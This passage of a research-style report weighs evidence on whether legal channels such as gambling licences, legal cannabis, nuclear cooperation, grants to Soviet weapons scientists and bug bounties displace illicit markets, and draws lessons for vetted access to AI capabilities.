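The government would have met a 90 per cent target without taking any customers from the unlicensed companies, because all the growth came from new gambling. If gambling on licensed sites also harms people, total harm has gone up. But licensing may also have had a benefit that the table can't show. If unlicensed takings would have risen to 300 million without it, the legal channel prevented two thirds of them.

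The illicit market can also grow while the rate stays the same. Licensed online revenue in Sweden grew by 3.3 per cent in 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *Swedish gambling revenue rose slightly in 2025*. If the rate had not changed that year, unlicensed revenue would also have grown by 3.3 per cent. A government therefore has to measure the illicit market itself, before and after licensing.

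The calculation can turn out well, as it did in Canada after the country legalised recreational cannabis in October 2018. In Health Canada's surveys of people aged 16 and over, the share who had used cannabis in the past year rose from about 22 per cent in 2018 to 26 per cent in 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of users who usually got cannabis from legal shops and websites rose from 37 per cent in 2019 to about 72 per cent.

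That leaves 28 per cent of 26, or about 7 in every 100 people, who usually got cannabis some other way in 2024. Before legalisation the figure was close to 22, since almost nobody except medical patients had a legal source. The illicit market seems to have lost most of its regular customers even though more people used the drug. The true fall may be larger, because the remaining 7 include people who grow their own or get it from friends. It may also be smaller, because these figures count users rather than grams, and heavy users have the strongest reason to look for a cheaper dealer.

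### When legal supply replaced illegal supply

Price seems to have mattered a good deal in Canada's cannabis market. In 2019, buyers told Statistics Canada that they paid about $10 a gram for legal cannabis and less than $6 for illegal cannabis. Legal prices then fell, and customers moved to the legal market. High prices could also have kept Chinese ivory buyers with smugglers from 2009, when the government announced what it would charge for legal ivory. Some analysts blamed the government for charging too much to compete. But the price cannot explain how the disputed jump in poaching began, because the jump came before the announcement.

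Convenience is hard to separate from price, because Canada went from a few hundred licensed shops to more than 3,000 while legal cannabis got cheaper. In gambling, the rules meant to protect players make licensed sites less attractive. Gustaf Hoffstedt, head of Sweden's online gambling trade association, told SoloAzar that about a quarter of online casino play was unlicensed, and blamed restrictions such as the ban on loyalty programmes. His members would profit from looser rules, but casino games are also where Sweden's licensed share is lowest. A government might reasonably accept a smaller licensed share in exchange for limits that protect the players who stay on licensed sites.

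A legal channel also needs a way to distinguish its goods from illegal ones. China's identity cards for ivory carvings failed because dealers could separate the cards from the carvings. The problem is smaller in gambling because the licence belongs to the company, and an unlicensed site cannot easily pass its bets through a licensed one. Customers may still be unable to tell licensed sites from unlicensed ones. The problem is greater for anything sellers can copy, such as knowledge of a software flaw.

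Enforcement has to continue after the legal channel opens, and in Sweden it has been patchy. Focus Gaming News' *ATG says progress being made against unlicensed gambling in Sweden* summarises a study by ATG, a licensed betting company. Of the 20 most visited unlicensed sites, 14 used the same software platforms as licensed companies, eight accepted direct payments from Swedish banks, and five were already on the regulator's blacklist. The platform and payment figures also suggest a remedy that an outright ban would not offer. A platform supplier that serves both licensed and unlicensed sites has licensed business to lose, so the regulator can make it choose between them.

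## What vetted access did in nuclear and pathogen research

Unlike licensed cannabis shops, suppliers of nuclear technology and dangerous pathogens supply few users and vet them first, because the harm from a single leak could outweigh all the other effects of providing access. AI developers who relax their biology safeguards for vetted researchers face the same problem, so nuclear and pathogen research is probably the closest precedent for tiered access to dangerous AI capabilities.

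### Peaceful technology in return for inspections

Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, and power reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. From the 1950s the United States and other suppliers offered reactors, fuel and training to countries that accepted limits on their use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this arrangement general. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article 4 guarantees them peaceful technology, which can include enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel).

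Suppliers tightened the terms slowly. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), the United States began only in 1978 to require inspection of all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which most exporters belong, adopted the same requirement in 1992.

Defenders of the bargain say it led to some switching. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) argues from case studies that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join the treaty, which made it harder for them to seek weapons later. Critics worry about leakage, since engineers trained for power stations can also work on bombs. They also worry about cover, because a country can use its power programme as an excuse for buying enrichment equipment, as Iran has done.

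### Cooperation agreements and weapons programmes

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested the bargain with data on more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for aid that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

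Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) debated the finding in the same journal, in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's research links proliferation to a narrower category, "sensitive" aid, meaning enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. If most of the danger comes from sensitive aid, a supplier could withhold it and sell the rest fairly safely. Fuhrmann thinks no nuclear aid is safe in this sense.

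Miller asked whether countries with nuclear power are more likely to seek weapons. He recorded, for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, whether it had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme the following year. The answer depended on whether he counted unfinished reactors. The last column below is calculated from his percentages.

| What counts as an energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, without one | With one | Weapons programmes started, without and with |
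|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% | 14 and 1 |
| A reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% | 11 and 4 |

The apparent link between nuclear power and weapons programmes in the bottom row rests on four weapons programmes. One of them was Iran's, which began while work on the country's reactor was suspended. Rich industrial countries are also better able to build both reactors and bombs. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, an energy programme multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, while industrial capacity multiplied them by 7.24. In seven of his nine models, energy programmes went with lower odds of seeking weapons, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine.

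Miller acknowledges that a study with only 15 weapons programmes to explain could easily miss a real effect. His comparison of success rates is even more fragile. Among countries that sought weapons, four of the nine with an energy programme got them (about 44 per cent), as did three of the eight without one (about 38 per cent). Counting North Korea as having had an energy programme changes the rates to 50 per cent and about 29 per cent.

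Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they count different things. More than 20 countries, including Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller lists those five as having sought weapons without an energy programme. If they signed before they sought weapons, they support Fuhrmann's finding but count against a link between energy programmes and seeking weapons in Miller's data. Fuhrmann's comparison is more useful to a supplier deciding whether to train another country's physicists, and Miller's to one deciding whether to build a power station in a country that already has research reactors. In the Middle East, the decision is usually about a power station.

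### Selection in both directions

Neither study can rule out selection, because governments that already want weapons have a reason to seek nuclear aid. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries want a bomb, and that 15 of those 20 sign a cooperation agreement, along with 40 of the other 80. Suppose also that a fifth of the countries that want a bomb start a weapons programme whether or not they sign, and that no other country does. Three of the 55 signatories (5.5 per cent) would then start a programme, compared with one of the 45 non-signatories (2.2 per cent). Signatories would be about two and a half times as likely to start one, even though the agreements had no effect.

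Researchers can adjust for wealth, alliances and past conflicts, but they cannot directly measure what a government secretly wants. Miller measures reactors a year before the weapons programme, which only partly helps. Sweden designed its energy programme in the late 1940s to lay the groundwork for a bomb, so its wish for a weapon came years before its first reactor.

Suppliers also choose whom to help, but in effect they vetted countries for political ties rather than for the risk of misuse. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that they mostly aided allies, democracies and the enemies of their enemies, and that concern about proliferation explained little. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier has a motive to want nuclear weapons.

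Selection could also have made nuclear power look safer than it is. A government determined to get a bomb may avoid a public energy programme because it attracts inspectors. Iraq did roughly this after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. In 1983 the CIA judged that an Iraqi weapon by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead worked in secret on enriching uranium, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort. In the terms used for AI access, this was displacement, and supervising the legal channel more closely would not have caught it.

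### Monitoring and continued supply

Miller thinks nuclear power rarely leads to weapons because it makes a weapons programme easier to detect and more expensive to continue. He compared 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. When a country also had an energy programme, analysts underestimated its weapons programme in 14.8 per cent of assessments and overestimated it in 48.1 per cent. When it had no energy programme, they underestimated it in 51.5 per cent and overestimated it in 15.2 per cent. The share of correct assessments was similar, at 37 per cent with an energy programme and 33 per cent without, so the legal channel mostly replaced underestimates with overestimates. Overestimating is preferable when the threat is a bomb, though less so for a country under false suspicion. Governments choose what to declassify, so the sample may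 be unrepresentative.

The United States imposed sanctions on countries seeking nuclear weapons in 29 per cent of years if they had nuclear energy programmes, and in 8.9 per cent if they did not. Countries that relied on foreign fuel were vulnerable to this pressure. At the time of Miller's study, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American pressure, most said that Taiwan had to give in because reactors would soon supply half its electricity and the Americans controlled the fuel. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, though American threats to withdraw military protection also mattered.

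This control depends on the supplier's willingness to use it. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived the sanctions when it had other priorities, and both countries built nuclear weapons. The control also depends on the customer needing further deliveries. Similarly, an AI developer can close a user's account, but that affects only future requests.

### Paying former Soviet weapons scientists

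When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. They set up programmes to pay them for civilian research, including the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, and some scientists went unpaid for long periods.

In 2002 and 2003, Ball and Gerber surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes to find out whether Western grants made them less willing to work for rogue states (*Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, 2005). According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a report of a lecture by Deborah Ball, 21 per cent said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The share was 12 per cent among scientists who had received Western grants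 and 25 per cent among the rest. These figures are not quite consistent, because half the sample had received grants, which would put the overall share at about 18.5 per cent.

Ball concluded that "the programs work". If the difference is real and the grants caused it, every 100 grants reduced the number of scientists willing to consider such a move by 13. But the survey measured stated willingness rather than conduct. Grant holders knew what Western governments were paying to prevent, which gave them a reason to answer no. Someone who answered yes may have wanted an ordinary physics job in Syria. The programme being evaluated also paid for the survey, and the Ministry of Atomic Energy kept the researchers out of its institutes, so many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons were probably missing from the sample.

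Selection is a problem here too, because scientists who win grants tend to have better prospects at home and would probably be less tempted by North Korea anyway. Rejected applicants would be a better comparison group, but they made up only 12 per cent of the sample, about 70 people, and the 25 per cent figure combines them with scientists who never applied.

The evidence on what weapons scientists did after losing legal work is thin and mostly reassuring. Schweitzer wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Most of those who left evidently found harmless work, but some tried to sell their expertise. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the Obolensk biological laboratory,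 was desperate for work in 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. About 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons programme emigrated, and nobody knows how many went to countries that wanted such weapons.

A grant scheme for ordinary scientists allowed a much cleaner test. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500 each, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 basic researchers in the former Soviet Union. Applicants needed at least three publications in leading journals since 1988. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2011) compared scientists who just met this requirement with those who just missed it. The two groups should have been similar in other respects. She used publication records to track what the scientists actually did.

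The $500 grant more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cut-off and kept people in science, particularly outside Moscow. It seems to have reduced emigration only in Moscow. An additional $1,000 grant for the research teams of top scientists seems to have made emigration easier, probably because it kept them productive enough to find jobs abroad. Most scientists who emigrated in these years presumably did not leave to build weapons. But funding that keeps scientists practised in a dangerous skill may also help them sell it, so a programme that pays weapons scientists should try to move them into fields where that skill is of little use. In Ball and Gerber's survey, 61 per cent of scientists said Western funding had encouraged more research with non-military uses.

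### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

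For the scientific part of the case, investigators matched rare genetic variants in the spores to a flask in Ivins's care. A National Academies committee reviewed this work in 2011. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source, but said that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his unusual night-time hours in the laboratory. An insider attack is the most likely explanation, but it has not been proven.

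If the FBI was right, this was a serious case of leakage. Ivins had been at the institute for about twenty years, and growing anthrax spores was part of his job, so preparing an attack could look much like ordinary research. He also helped investigators with the case. The FBI spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, a former Fort Detrick scientist whom the government later cleared. It took most of a decade to settle on Ivins, even though few people had the necessary skills and access.

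Better vetting might have helped. An expert panel that read Ivins's psychiatric records reported in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that the army could have found this out if it had looked. But an employer that asks about mental health gives its staff a reason to avoid treatment, so it could end up with employees who are just as ill but harder to identify.

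### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam in 1972 at a contractor for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974, and later that year Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Around the same time, his employer had him translate German centrifuge designs into Dutch. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, knowing the designs and which firms made the parts, and went on to run the country's enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

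The think tank Carnegie (2010) notes that countries seeking nuclear weapons rarely manage without help from other states, companies and illicit networks. Khan's career involved all of these. Studies that compare countries by their agreements or reactors largely miss it, because the Netherlands was supplying its own industry rather than Pakistan's, and most of the harm appeared elsewhere. The designs could be copied, so one employee's access in Amsterdam eventually helped several governments.

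A check in 1972 could not have detected a decision that Khan apparently made in 1974. Vetting examines a person's past, but loyalty, finances and mental health can change afterwards. Managers also usually give experienced people more sensitive work and watch them less closely, and these people learn which records anyone reads. Khan saw the German designs because he was assigned to translate them.

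Later monitoring can catch some of these changes, but someone has to act on what it finds. Khan's colleague Frits Veerman reported his suspicions about him. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in the mid-1970s, said in 2005 that the authorities had considered arresting Khan in 1975 but let him go because the CIA wanted to keep watching him.

### How the number of people admitted drives the risk

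If a channel admits T people, and each has the same independent chance l of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak is

**1 − (1 − l)^T**

The term (1 − l) is the chance that one person causes no leak, and raising it to the power T gives the chance that nobody causes one.

| People admitted (T) | l = 1 in 10,000 | l = 1 in 1,000 | l = 1 in 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
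| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If one in every 1,000 people given access would leak, an organisation that admits 1,000 people has a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, it could admit no more than 51. If better vetting or generous salaries halved the rate, the largest effect that Ball and Gerber's figures would suggest for the Russian grants, the chance among 1,000 people would fall to 39 per cent. Doubling the number of people would cancel the gain. After the anthrax letters, the United States introduced FBI background checks for people who handle dangerous pathogens, but it also greatly expanded biodefence research and so gave more people access.

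For drugs or ivory, the expected number of leaks, T times l, is usually the better measure, since each leak adds about as much harm as the last. The chance of at least one leak matters more for something like a centrifuge design, because the first leaked copy may cause most of the harm.

People can also become a risk in any year after they are admitted. If l is the yearly chance per person, T should be the number of people multiplied by the years each of them has access. A laboratory with 500 staff and a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 per person has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one insider in one year and 39 per cent over ten. Entry checks can only remove people who already pose a risk when they arrive. Withdrawing access from people who no longer need it reduces the risk without turning away any applicants.

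In practice, people's chances of leaking are not independent. The Soviet collapse cut the income of thousands of weapons scientists at once, and a war or a round of dismissals could affect many vetted people in the same way. For a given average l, such shared shocks make both years with no leak and years with several leaks more common. A clean record can therefore make the risk look lower than it is. Even if the chances were independent, 1,000 people could work for three years without a leak and the yearly rate might still be as high as 1 in 1,000 per person, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak in the fourth year would be 63 per cent.

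Requiring two people for any dangerous step can reduce misuse more than further vetting. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to misuse the material, and the two are unconnected, the chance that both are willing is one in a million. The real figure will be higher, since colleagues can recruit or deceive each other, and people often sign for a trusted colleague without checking. But the rule still works against someone who becomes dishonest after being hired, provided the second person is actually watching.

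## Paying hackers for software flaws

Many bug bounty programmes can admit almost anyone because hackers bring dangerous knowledge to the company, whereas a laboratory that works with anthrax has to vet its staff because it gives them access to something dangerous. Companies that run bounties have to worry more about what hackers do while searching, and about who else learns of a flaw before engineers repair it.

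### From report to repair

A company that opens a bug bounty publishes its scope, the list of systems that outsiders may test, and usually promises not to sue anyone who follows the rules. A hacker who finds a flaw sends a private report with the steps needed to reproduce it. Staff at the company, or at a platform it hires such as HackerOne, triage the report by checking that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it, and by estimating how much damage an attacker could do with it. The company usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays more for severe ones. Engineers write a fix, users install it, and the hacker can often publish an account of the flaw afterwards.

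The first-come rule gives hunters a reason to report at once, but a hunter who finds a real flaw can earn nothing if someone else reported it first. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that more than one party had reported 77 of 352 serious flaws in Android, Google's phone software.

Exploit brokers buy flaws to resell to customers such as governments, which use them for spying and police work. Zerodium, for example, advertised rewards of more than a million dollars for iPhone flaws. A flaw keeps its value only while the software's maker doesn't know about it, so the seller has to keep it secret. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes an economic model built with researchers at MIT, argues that this secrecy keeps many hackers away from brokers, even though brokers pay more than bug bounties.

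Some security companies fall between the two. iDefense and TippingPoint's Zero Day Initiative bought flaws from hunters and used the knowledge to protect their own customers. The Zero Day Initiative also worked with software makers to fix the flaws. Most of the research on whether paying for flaws reduces attacks is about intermediaries like these.

### What the legal promise covers

A hunter needs protection from both the company and the state. The American good-faith policy of 2022 applies to federal prosecutors, who must consult the US Department of Justice's computer crime section before charging anyone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To go ahead against its advice, they must inform the deputy attorney general and in some cases get approval. The policy directs them to focus on people who had no permission to use a computer at all, or who knowingly entered a part of it that was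 closed to them, such as other users' email. A clear scope therefore helps an honest hunter show that the company gave permission.

Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy does not stop a company from suing. Protection from a lawsuit therefore has to come from the company's own promise. Neither the policy nor that promise binds third parties, so if a hunter follows a flaw from the company's website onto a supplier's server, the supplier can still object.

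Legal protection probably does more to encourage honest reports than to convert criminals. It may lead people who find a flaw by accident to report it when they would otherwise have feared a lawsuit, but stealing data remains a crime.

### Did paid disclosure reduce attacks?

The most direct test studied flaws rather than hackers. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) used two years of security alerts, which detection systems produce when traffic looks like an attack, to compare flaws reported through a paid market with other flaws. Attackers took longer to exploit the flaws reported through the market, and the total number of alerts was lower, but these flaws were no less likely to be exploited.

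The journal version, by Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2012), again used two years of alerts. It also found fewer exploitation attempts and less widespread exploitation but, unlike the earlier version, it found a lower risk of exploitation too.

The two versions' findings may conflict less than they seem to, depending on how each version measured risk. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 20 of every 100 flaws however they are disclosed, but exploit ordinary flaws after one month and flaws from a paid market after three. At two months, they have exploited 20 of the ordinary flaws and none of the others. A measure of risk over time would show an improvement, while a count of all the flaws ever exploited would not. A change in the statistical model could also explain the conflict. The smaller number of attacks is the safest finding because it appears in both versions. The delay found in the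 2008 version is useful if people use the time to install fixes.

Neither version can establish whether the market caused the improvement. Hunters choose where to sell and buyers choose what to buy, so flaws from a paid market may differ from others in ways that affect how attackers use them. Alerts also miss any attack that the detection systems fail to recognise. A study of flaws cannot show whether any of the sellers would otherwise have dealt with criminals. In the formula for a channel's net effect, these results are evidence that k fell, meaning that each remaining attacker did less harm, but they provide little evidence about d, the share of harm that switching removes.

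### When a paid market leaks

A market for flaws could also make users worse off. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, modelled a race between an honest finder and an attacker to discover a single flaw. If the honest finder has a chance a of discovering it during the software's life, and the attacker has a chance b, then

**chance that the attacker finds it first = b × (1 − a/2)**

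The formula halves a because, if the honest finder and the attacker both discover the flaw, each is equally likely to have been first. A reward makes the honest finder work harder, which raises a. It also lowers b, because an attacker who expects to come second has less reason to search.

The model compares four arrangements. In the first, a public body based on America's Computer Emergency Response Team pays nothing for reports and warns everyone free of charge. In the second, a company pays finders and warns its subscribers, then leaks the flaw to expose everyone else and make subscriptions more valuable. In the third, the company does the same without leaking the flaw. In the fourth, a public body pays finders and warns everyone.

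The table applies the model's equations to the values Kannan and Telang use in their graphs, for the case where nobody finds a flaw without effort. Losses are in arbitrary units.

| Arrangement | Attacker finds the flaw first | Damage from attacks | Subscription fees | Total loss to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body, no reward | 42% | 13.9 | 0 | 13.9 |
| Paid market that leaks | 22% | 11.9 | 7.1 | 19.0 |
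| Paid market that does not leak | 37% | 12.6 | 0.3 | 12.9 |
| Public body that pays | 25% | 8.4 | 0 | 8.4 |

Users are worst off under the leaking market, even though the attacker wins the race about half as often as under the unpaid public body. Only a third of users subscribe at the most profitable fee, and the leak exposes the rest. In this example, attacks still do less damage than under the unpaid public body, but users lose more in fees than they gain in safety. A reader who cares only about misuse would therefore prefer the leaking market to the unpaid public body.

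Kannan and Telang found that the leaking market is almost always worse for users than the unpaid public body. The market that doesn't leak is better than the unpaid body only if few people would report flaws without payment. The paying public body does best until unpaid reports become so common that the ideal reward is zero. In the example, its rewards cost taxpayers another 2.4 units, but it still comes out well ahead.

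An ordinary bug bounty is closest to the fourth arrangement, since the software's maker pays and every user can get the fix. That is encouraging, but the model assumes that the honest finder never sells to criminals, so it does not test whether bounties draw finders away from criminal buyers. It also leaves out the work of fixing the flaw.

*Vulnerability Black Markets* (Radianti, Rich and Gonzalez, 2009) is mainly about repairs. It simulates the discovery of 1,000 flaws in one product over two years. When a legal market was added, good pay and word of mouth drew some criminal hackers into it. Reports from the legal market were also easier to act on, because bug hunters explain what they found. The legal market reduced users' exposure to known flaws when there were enough engineers to repair them. With too few engineers, unrepaired reports piled up until users were worse off than with no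 legal market, even though the number of hackers and their skill had not changed.

The simulation probably exaggerates this danger, because it counts every known but unrepaired flaw as exposure, even if only the maker knows about it. A flaw reported privately is less dangerous than one on sale to criminals. But reports can leak, and somebody else may find the same flaw before the maker repairs it. A company with a long backlog would do better to hire engineers than to raise its rewards.

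### Whether bounties outbid criminals

Price alone will draw hackers away from criminal buyers only if a bounty pays more than those buyers do, after allowing for the risk of arrest. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) contains some of the best data on what criminals pay. Allodi spent about six months building a credible identity to get into a Russian cybercrime forum, then analysed its advertisements from July 2010 to April 2017, which offered 89 exploits for 57 different flaws.

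Exploits sold on their own had a median price of about $2,000, and most cost between $150 and $8,000. Allodi compares this with Google's programme for its Chrome browser, where most rewards were $1,000 or less. Criminal buyers therefore seem to pay about twice as much per sale. A criminal can also sell the same exploit repeatedly, making $10,000 from five sales at the median price, while a hunter can realistically sell a flaw to its maker only once.

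But the two prices are for different goods. Allodi's data cover flaws that were already public, and half of the exploits sold on their own appeared on the forum more than 75 days after the flaw was disclosed. A bounty programme would normally pay nothing for those. The criminal price also includes the work of turning a flaw into a working attack, whereas a hunter may need to show only that the flaw exists. The data do not include what criminals pay for zero-days, the goods that both kinds of buyer want.

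A legal market may also push up the criminal price. Radianti and colleagues saw a forum member criticise a low offer for a browser exploit, saying iDefense would pay much more. Higher prices reward criminal sellers, but they also put off some buyers. In Allodi's data, doubling the price of a package of exploits was associated with roughly half the odds that attackers used the exploits in it on a large scale. This is only a correlation, and expensive exploits may suit targeted attacks better. But if the price itself deters buyers, a bounty could reduce attacks without persuading any criminal seller to sell legally.

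Companies cannot raise rewards indefinitely. HackerOne argues that six-figure payments for ordinary flaws would tempt developers and testers to quit their jobs and hunt bugs, leaving nobody to fix what they found. HackerOne makes money from bounties, so it has no obvious reason to play down what larger ones could achieve. Brokers and their government customers can pay more because they don't need to fix the flaws. A bounty programme must therefore rely partly on what brokers and criminals can't offer, such as public credit and freedom from arrest.

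### Repairing a flaw that an attacker already knows

A bounty can also reduce harm even if no criminal switches to legal work. If a hunter reports a flaw that an attacker is secretly using, the attacker's exploit stops working on every machine that installs the fix. This benefit depends on how often two people independently find the same flaw, which security researchers call rediscovery.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's 2017 study for the research organisation RAND, used records of 207 exploits from a private group, which she treated as a stand-in for a government's hackers. In a typical year, outsiders found and published 5.7 per cent of the flaws the group was keeping secret. The figure was 0.87 per cent over 90 days and 40 per cent over the full 14 years of records.

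Herr and colleagues instead counted how often at least two parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker. Their first version, published in July 2017, put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent within a year, according to Naked Security. They had relied on Chrome's own labels for duplicate reports, but many of the reports labelled as duplicates turned out to come from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting twice. The corrected version of October 2017 covers 2,679 flaws and gives an overall rate of 12.7 per cent. The rate was 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL (a widely used encryption library), 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for the Firefox browser and 21.9 per cent for Android.

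The table shows how an attacker's stock of 100 secret flaws would shrink at these rates, assuming the attacker finds no new ones and every repair reaches the intended victims.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Flaws lost after one year | Flaws lost after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6 | 25 |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, overall) | 13 | 49 |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 22 | 71 |

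RAND's measure fits this question better because it tracks how much of a secret stock of flaws becomes public. Herr and colleagues mostly measured overlap among people willing to report flaws to the software's maker, and skilled attackers may look in different places. Herr and colleagues also quote figures from the bounty company Bugcrowd, which show the least overlap for the most severe flaws, at 16.9 per cent, compared with 28.1 per cent for the next level down.

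RAND's headline figure may be too low. It is a median across one-year periods, so a few years with many discoveries would hardly affect it. In the same data, a quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and the average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. If flaws became public at a steady rate, that average would mean about 13 per cent did so each year, almost the same as the corrected figure from Herr and colleagues.

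Bounties cause only some of these losses, because companies' own staff find many flaws and some outsiders would report theirs without pay. If bounty hunters made a third of all discoveries, a rate of 12.7 per cent would mean that the attacker lost about four flaws to them in the first year. This loss matters less if the attacker can easily find replacements. Ablon notes that low rediscovery could mean that software contains a great many flaws, in which case repairing one gives only modest protection.

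Repairs can also help attackers by showing them where a flaw was. Criminals on the forum that Allodi studied mainly used flaws that were already public, and over the years their exploits appeared sooner after disclosure. A repair therefore stops the few who already knew about a flaw from using it on updated systems, but may reveal it to many others, who can use it against anyone slow to update. Releasing a repair is probably worthwhile for software that updates itself within days, but could do more harm than good for hospital equipment that nobody updates for years.

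Speed also matters before the repair, because others may soon find the same flaw. More than 60 per cent of repeat discoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. The true number of later discoveries is probably higher, since people have little reason to report a flaw after its repair and criminals have no reason to report one at all.

These estimates are also old. Herr and colleagues point out that when anyone can use a testing tool, different people are more likely to find the same flaw. If attackers and defenders now search code with similar AI models, rediscovery may well be more common than it was in 2017. That would make it more important to fix flaws, and to do so quickly.

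### Criminals who collect bounties

A company may learn little about a hacker by paying him a bounty. Anthropic's case records describe a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, who claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. He also used Claude while taking data from thousands of customers of a business software supplier. If his claim about the bounties is true, the two companies may still have got two real flaws repaired for $7,000, so the programmes could have helped them without reducing his crimes.

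He also appeared to collect bounty reports to learn about his targets. A detailed report can reveal which software a company uses and what kinds of mistakes its programmers make, even after the company has fixed the flaw. Companies that let hunters publish could delay publication until most users have updated, and could remove details of internal systems. The drawback is that published reports also teach honest hunters and give them public credit.

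Uber's programme failed in a different way, because the company used it to disguise a crime. In late 2016 two hackers took data on about 57 million of Uber's passengers and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through the programme and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. It did not tell the people affected or the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating the company's security, until November 2017, when a new chief executive made the theft public. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer at the time of the theft, was convicted in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony.

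After Uber paid them, the two thieves stole data from the training website Lynda.com and tried to extort money from that company too, so the payment did not turn them into bounty hunters. A bounty differs from a ransom in the order of events. In a bounty program, the company sets the rules and prices before anyone looks for flaws, and a hunter who comes across personal data stops and reports it. If someone takes the data first and then names a price, the company is paying a ransom, even if it pays through the bounty platform.

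### Stocks of flaws that nobody repairs

Exploits made for governments are more likely to leak than bounty reports. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the United States and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Over about three years he had taken at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million.

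Williams had a senior, well-paid and legal career in the field, so his case counts against the idea that legal work removes the temptation to sell elsewhere. Like A. Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge designs, he was a trusted employee who took something that others could copy. A single case doesn't show how common such thefts are.

The case also gives governments a reason to prefer bounties to brokers when they can choose. An employee of a bounty platform could steal reports too, but most would lose much of their value within weeks or months as makers repaired the flaws. A contractor's exploits keep their value because everyone involved tries to keep the flaws from being repaired. If a thief sells the exploits, the original owner can protect potential victims only by telling the maker, whose repairs would also stop the owner's exploits from working.

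### The flood of AI-written reports

An open bounty can also fail without any criminal involvement. Since language models became widely available, people have used them to write long, plausible reports of flaws that do not exist. Sending a report takes almost no effort and may earn a reward if the model happens to be right, but a maintainer may need hours to establish that a report is wrong.

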